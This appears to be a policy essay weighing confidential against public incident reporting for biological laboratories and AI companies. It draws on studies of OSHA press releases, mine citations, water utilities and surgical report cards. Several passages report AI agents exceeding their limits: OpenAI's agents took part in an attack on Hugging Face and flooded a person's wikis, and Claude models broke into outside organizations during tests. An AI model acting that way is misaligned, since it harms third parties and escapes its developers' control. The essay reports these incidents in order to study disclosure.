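Suppose that disclosing an accident would cost a university $1 million in lost donations and extra inspections, while being caught in a cover-up would cost $5 million. If the university cared only about money, it would hide the accident whenever it thought the chance of discovery was below 20 percent. If publicity doubled the cost of disclosure to $2 million, it would hide the accident whenever that chance was below 40 percent. The stigma argument is that publicity encourages concealment in this way, and it is correct as long as publicity changes nothing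 else.

But publicity also makes an unreported accident more likely to be discovered. If a university posts all its reports, an injured technician can check whether her accident is included, and so can everyone who worked beside her. Under a confidential system, she might assume that the university had told the regulator. If posting raised the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent in this example, the university would do better to disclose, even though disclosure would hurt it more than under a confidential system. This applies only to accidents that more than one person knows about.

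Audits and multiple sources of reports can further raise the chance that an incident is discovered. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. In a laboratory, a cleaner or an animal keeper may notice a spill that a scientist is reluctant to report.

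Institutions can also avoid reporting without hiding anything, by deciding that an event does not qualify. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same problem. Clearer rules about what must be reported might have fixed this, but more protection for the people who report would not have.

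### Designs that separate learning from blame

In its 2010 study, GAO suggested how a reporting system for all biological laboratories could overcome workers' fears. Reporting would be voluntary and open to everyone in the building, including guards and cleaners. They would report hazards and less serious incidents online or by post, using their own words, because people who have to classify an event before reporting it may give up. The system would be confidential rather than anonymous, to allow follow-up questions.

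Workers could also choose between reporting to their own institution and to an outside body. When a report goes up through supervisors, each one decides whether to pass it on and rewords it. An outside channel avoids this, and it helps workers who fear that a regulator would punish them. The Department of Veterans Affairs offered both options at its hospitals. NASA ran the outside program for nearly ten years before the department canceled it. NIH's draft would give workers no outside channel.

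GAO also suggested giving laboratories limited immunity when they report some violations of the select agent rules, as the FAA does for pilots. This would address the fear of punishment that the inspector general later found to be common, without hiding anything from the public.

CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared, so the system it designed for AI relies less on volunteers. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, while the public could report through a separate channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. A company that stayed silent would risk a customer or journalist reporting the incident first.

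Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table's last column is a judgment about which option someone persuaded by the stigma argument would prefer.

| Choice | Options | Preference under the stigma argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments | Employees, to a body that cannot punish them |
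| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | No clear preference |
| How far events had gone | Hazards, exposure to a hazard, near misses or harm | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterward | Sharing information, public disclosure, audits or penalties | Sharing lessons without names |

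A system that met these preferences would closely resemble NASA's reporting system for pilots, but a good design does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined NASA's railroad version, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that such a system would suit AI. AI companies compete intensely, share little about how they build their models, and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

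Fear of identification reportedly persists even in anonymous systems. It can also affect reporting within an organization if the law requires the organization to pass reports to the government with names attached. This supports the stigma argument and is a reason for NIH to keep technicians' names out of the reports from the start.

In 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software and gets much of its money from technology companies, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The main objection is that the companies would control it. If they chose what to submit and who could read it, they could learn from one another while the public learned nothing. The nuclear industry's private institute has the same weakness, but it operates alongside broad public reporting. US law places no comparable reporting duty on AI companies, so an exchange they controlled could become a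 substitute for public disclosure.

### After a lawsuit

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may make other AI companies more cautious about what they disclose. Their fear would be of liability more than stigma, but it could affect reports in the same way. The state would have known about the attack anyway, because Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI added an account of the warning signs its staff had missed and access to its agents' recorded reasoning. A cautious lawyer would advise the next company to leave out this kind of material.

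If the lawsuit does discourage disclosure, the effect will probably appear in the content of the announcements before it appears in their number. A count would be a poor measure in any case, since a company that became better at containing its models would also have fewer incidents to announce. It would be more useful to compare disclosures from before and after November 16, 2026, when the state sued, on these points:

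- how long the company waited between discovering an incident and announcing it
- whether it said what its staff had known earlier and what they did about it
- whether it let outside investigators read the agents' transcripts
- how many incidents outsiders exposed that the company already knew about

The lawsuit is only three weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether it has made OpenAI less forthcoming. If OpenAI became less forthcoming and its competitors did not, the lawsuit would be a likely cause. If they all did, the lawsuit might have frightened the whole industry, but there could be another cause. New York's reporting law will complicate the comparison from January 1, 2027, because companies may start to publish only what they have already had to report to the state.

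Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk without allowing secrecy. The NTSB publishes its conclusions about the cause of an accident, but federal law doesn't allow them as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could cover a company's own published account of an AI incident, while leaving its logs, emails and employees' testimony available to the court. The company would then have less reason to let its lawyers write the account, though the contents would still embarrass it.

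## The transparency argument: does publication make anyone safer?

Supporters of publication predict that organizations will take more care if their failures become public, that others will learn from those failures, and that the public will trust an organization more if it admits its failures. Some also make the moral claim that organizations owe the facts to the people they put at risk, which could be true even if publication prevented no accidents.

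There seems to be no study of whether publishing incident reports makes biological laboratories or AI companies safer. The best measurements come from factories, mines, water utilities and hospitals.

### Naming violators

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so an employer fined $39,000 was probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other employers.

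After an OSHA press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught. The effect weakened with distance but extended to 50 kilometers, and fewer workers were injured or killed. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. His 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* estimated 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on the method, but both versions report the same 73 percent reduction.

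The draft found an improvement only where labor unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself was unionized. Employers apparently worried that their workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers may have mattered too. Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the company.

Mines provide a second test. After a disaster killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the US financial regulator to list their safety citations in their financial reports. Anyone could already find the citations on the mine regulator's website, but it had few visitors. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 affected owners with other mines.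 Citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When an owner reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.4 percent, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. The same facts had more effect in a document that investors read than on a website that few people visited. Under NIH's draft policy, each university would post incident reports on its own site, where they may have little effect if few people read them.

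The evidence from drinking water is harder to interpret. Since 1998, US water utilities have had to report their violations to customers every year. Large utilities must mail the report, medium-sized ones can print it in a newspaper, and the smallest only have to supply it on request. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts and estimated that those required to mail reports cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent, and severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

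*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) extended the research to the whole country. Health violations fell by about a third, and the improvement lasted at least four years. The improvement did not clearly depend on how the utilities delivered the reports, or on their customers' income or politics, and customers cannot switch to another water company. Baker and colleagues therefore think utilities most likely improved because they learned about their own problems by measuring and reporting them. If that is right, a confidential report to a regulator might have worked just as well.

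Some of the improvement may also not be real. Earlier researchers had found utilities taking samples in ways that avoided detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues had no practical way to check for this nationwide.

### When hospitals avoided the sickest patients

Publication can also make people less safe. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill its patients were. It added results for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published similar figures that November. Several studies found that the care of bypass patients in New York improved greatly.

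*Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) pointed out a flaw in this evidence. A hospital that stops operating on its sickest patients will have a lower death rate among its surgical patients, even if more of the patients it turns away die. The study therefore included elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

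Dranove and colleagues found that surgery had shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (NBER, 2002) reports that the sicker patients had more heart failure and more repeat heart attacks, and that their care cost more. Healthier patients had more bypasses without any measurable benefit. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, but this benefit did not make up for the harm. In a separate survey that the researchers cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that publication had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypasses.

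The study covers only the first few years, and later research is more favorable. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that reviews mostly find a positive effect on patients, although the results vary too much for a firm conclusion. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest improvements in some outcomes and a tendency to avoid risky cases.

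Publishing a number gives people a reason to improve it in the easiest way. A surgeon may refuse a dying patient. A laboratory could give up work on dangerous pathogens, which would be a loss if the work was leading to a vaccine. An AI company could run fewer tests or search its records less thoroughly. Anthropic had break-ins to announce in July only because it had looked for them.

### Would publicity deter laboratories and AI companies?

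The studies of OSHA and the mines concern violations that government inspectors found. An employer could not avoid the publicity by keeping quiet, only by obeying the rules. Laboratories mostly report their own accidents, so publicity can penalize honest reporting as well as carelessness. The two studies are therefore better evidence for publishing what inspectors find in laboratories than for publishing what laboratories report about themselves. Water utilities are a closer comparison because they test their own water, and some manipulated the tests.

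AI companies fall somewhere in between. A victim such as Hugging Face may reveal a break-in, but a company can still decide how thoroughly to search its own logs.

Serious laboratory accidents are also too rare for this kind of study. Canada confirmed three laboratory infections in 2023. If publicity reduced that number by 13 percent, as it reduced injuries in mines, there would be about one fewer infection every two and a half years, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Researchers would have to count more common events, such as needlesticks and spills, but publicity could change how often people report them.

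Johnson's result depended on other employers hearing the news and fearing they would be next. This may happen more readily among frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and they follow one another closely. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to start its own search two days later. This is only one case, but Anthropic reacted to a competitor's bad publicity much as the employers near a publicized workplace did.

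The role of unions is harder to extend to AI and biological research. AI engineers seldom belong to a union, but they can easily find other jobs, so their employers have reason to care what they think. A graduate student who needs a supervisor's recommendation has much less power. Even in the industries Johnson studied, press releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

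### What other laboratories could learn

Gillum, Vogel and Moritz (2021), who all work in biosafety and biosecurity, argue in *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide and increase public trust* that laboratories would have fewer accidents if they could learn from one another's mistakes. They want laboratories to report incidents to a neutral third party, possibly by expanding a database of laboratory-acquired infections run by ABSA International. At the time, the database contained only cases from published research papers.

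The argument is plausible, and the two *Neisseria* deaths in 2000 show what can happen when laboratories don't hear about earlier infections. But people can learn only from reports they read. Many laboratories record accidents in a ledger or computer system and never share them with the wider profession, according to Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*. Posting those records on an obscure web page might make little difference. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, found that the annual water reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

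Under NIH's draft, a biosafety officer who wanted to know whether other laboratories had had trouble with a type of centrifuge would have to search one university website after another. NIH could fix this with little extra work by putting all the reports into a single searchable database, since its draft form already numbers every report and sorts incidents into standard categories, such as needlesticks, spills and equipment failures.

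Scientists also read journals more than they read safety notices. One member told ABSA International that papers on NIH-funded research could describe the precautions used, perhaps in the supplementary material. Other laboratories planning the same experiment would then see the precautions along with the method.

Another laboratory that finds the right report needs more than a description of the event, and NIH asks for some of those details on its form: the root cause, the training that the people involved had received, and a timeline for repairs the university has not yet made. But NIH does not specifically ask for the make and model of equipment that failed, which the nuclear industry's written reports include. It also forbids attachments, so a university could not include a photograph of a cracked seal. NIH wants the reports in lay language as far as possible, which will make them more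 useful to neighbors than to engineers.

The form does not ask how many people work in the laboratory or for how many hours, so readers cannot calculate an accident rate. AI companies have a similar problem. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. But a model can break into a real company only if it can reach the internet, so the rate among runs with a live connection would better show how often the models misbehave when they have the opportunity.

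### Forty incidents against none

Suppose two university laboratories in the same city study similar pathogens. In one year, Laboratory A posts 40 minor incidents, mostly small spills, bites and needlesticks, and Laboratory B posts none. A resident who compares their websites would probably rather live near Laboratory B.

The table adds information that the resident cannot see.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
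|---|---|---|
| Incidents posted | 40 | 0 |
| Hours worked | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents posted per 100,000 hours | 10 | 0 |
| Injuries treated at the staff clinic | 22 | 3 |
| Treated injuries per 100,000 hours | 5.5 | 6 |
| Treated injuries that the laboratory posted | 20 | 0 |

Laboratory A is eight times as large, which explains part of the difference. If Laboratory B had incidents at the same rate and posted them just as reliably, it would post five on average. Assuming the incidents were independent, its chance of posting none would be less than 1 percent. Laboratory B therefore either has incidents at a much lower rate or posts a much smaller share of them.

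The clinic's records show that staff at the two laboratories were injured at about the same rate, even though Laboratory A posted 20 of its 22 treated injuries and Laboratory B posted none of its three. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review of research on hospitals, similarly warns that a low count may reflect good teamwork, under-reporting or fear.

Neither set of figures is a good guide to the chance of a disaster, since a laboratory may have few needlesticks and a badly maintained exhaust system. An expert would learn more from reading Laboratory A's 40 reports than from counting them. If six spills involved the same type of tube, the expert could judge whether the managers were learning by checking whether the laboratory kept buying it or changed suppliers and had no more spills. An expert might also be suspicious of Laboratory B's empty page, since almost every busy laboratory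 has a spill now and then.

Most residents and many journalists will see only 40 and zero. If Laboratory A lost donations as a result, its managers would have a reason to become more like Laboratory B. NIH could reduce this risk by adding staff numbers and hours worked to each university's page, and by asking universities to compare their reports with clinic records every year. The comparison could be published as a percentage, without revealing anything about individual patients.

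### Does admitting a failure earn trust?

Psychologists have tested what happens when people reveal damaging facts about themselves before someone else does, which is called "stealing thunder". In a typical experiment, some participants read that a company announced its own problem, while others read that a journalist exposed it. Participants tend to find the company more credible if it spoke first, and may also think the problem is less serious. In mock trials, the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the admission was a tactic.

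These results suggest that OpenAI did itself less damage by announcing its role in the Hugging Face attack than by letting Reuters break the story of the German wiki. But the participants spent a few minutes reading about strangers, whereas a laboratory's neighbors may form their opinion over many years. The effect also has a drawback for the public, because if an admission makes the same accident look less serious, it helps a careless company as much as a careful one.

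Sargent, Sylvara and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of psychological safety in high-containment laboratories*, showed community residents two styles of incident report. One focused on the root cause and the other on what the laboratory had done to fix the problem. Residents thought the second style was a better sign of psychological safety, meaning that staff can speak up without fear. A university trying to reassure its neighbors would therefore write mostly about remedies, but other laboratories need to know the cause. NIH's form sensibly requires both the cause and the remedies.

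The survey did not test whether residents trusted a laboratory more if it published its incidents than if it published nothing. Other evidence is indirect. In 2010 a committee of the National Academies found widespread concern in Frederick, Maryland, about the planned expansion of the Army laboratory where Bruce Ivins had worked. The committee judged in *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* that more active community relations could relieve some of this concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes residents who were surprised to learn that such a laboratory was operating or being built nearby. It adds that in many well-known cases, universities had resisted reporting incidents to NIH and told the public little.

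Gillum and colleagues suggest that a fuller reporting system before COVID-19 would have reduced speculation about whether the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. That would have required the laboratory to take part and report honestly, and outsiders to believe its reports. A country suspected of hiding an accident cannot clear itself just by publishing its own reports.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, argues that greater transparency can increase public trust as part of a "trust-but-verify" approach. It cites a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. Honest disclosure of break-ins might well make more people worried or pessimistic. People who learn that a company cannot contain its models have good reason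 to trust it less, so this would not mean that disclosure had failed. A better goal is for people to trust the companies that deserve it, and for that they need reports that someone outside the company has checked.

### What people at risk are owed

The moral argument for publication does not depend on any of these measurements. Leivaditis and colleagues base part of the case for publishing surgical results on patients' autonomy. Patients cannot make a real choice about an operation without knowing something about the people who will perform it. On this view, patients have a claim to the information even if most never look at it.

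A laboratory's neighbors are in a different position, since nobody asks them to consent to each experiment. Their claim is stronger in one way, because they bear a risk they did not choose. They can still object at a public meeting, vote, or move away, but only if they know about the risk. The campaign group Biosafety Now similarly told NIH that transparency and public involvement should be a cornerstone of the new policy.

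If a BSL-3 laboratory's exhaust fan fails and the backup works, the neighbors have nothing to do that day. But before the university asks permission to expand, they may want to know whether the fan has failed four times this year. One objection to publishing such failures is that facts people cannot act on may frighten them needlessly. However, officials who keep the failures secret to prevent alarm have decided for the neighbors that the risk is acceptable.

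The claim covers only facts about risks that people actually bear, so neighbors have no right to hear about a bite from an uninfected mouse. The injured worker has a claim to know what was in the cage, and her colleagues may have one too. NIH's plan to post even minor incidents therefore needs another justification, such as learning from them. The claim also doesn't entitle anyone to know the location of a broken lock on a plague freezer, since publishing it would increase the risk to the neighbors.

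For some AI incidents, publication is a poor way to meet the obligation to warn those affected. OpenAI's agents filled Helmut Leitner's wikis with messages, and OpenAI owed him a direct warning because he might never have seen a notice on its website. Anthropic likewise owed a direct warning to the organizations that Claude models broke into, and it did contact them.

Other risks from AI have no identifiable set of victims. If a model might help cause a catastrophe, almost anyone could be harmed, and a company cannot write to everyone, so publication is the only practical way to inform the people at risk. California's confidential reports do not inform them, and the state's anonymized yearly summary will do so only if it describes what the models did and how their developers lost control of them.
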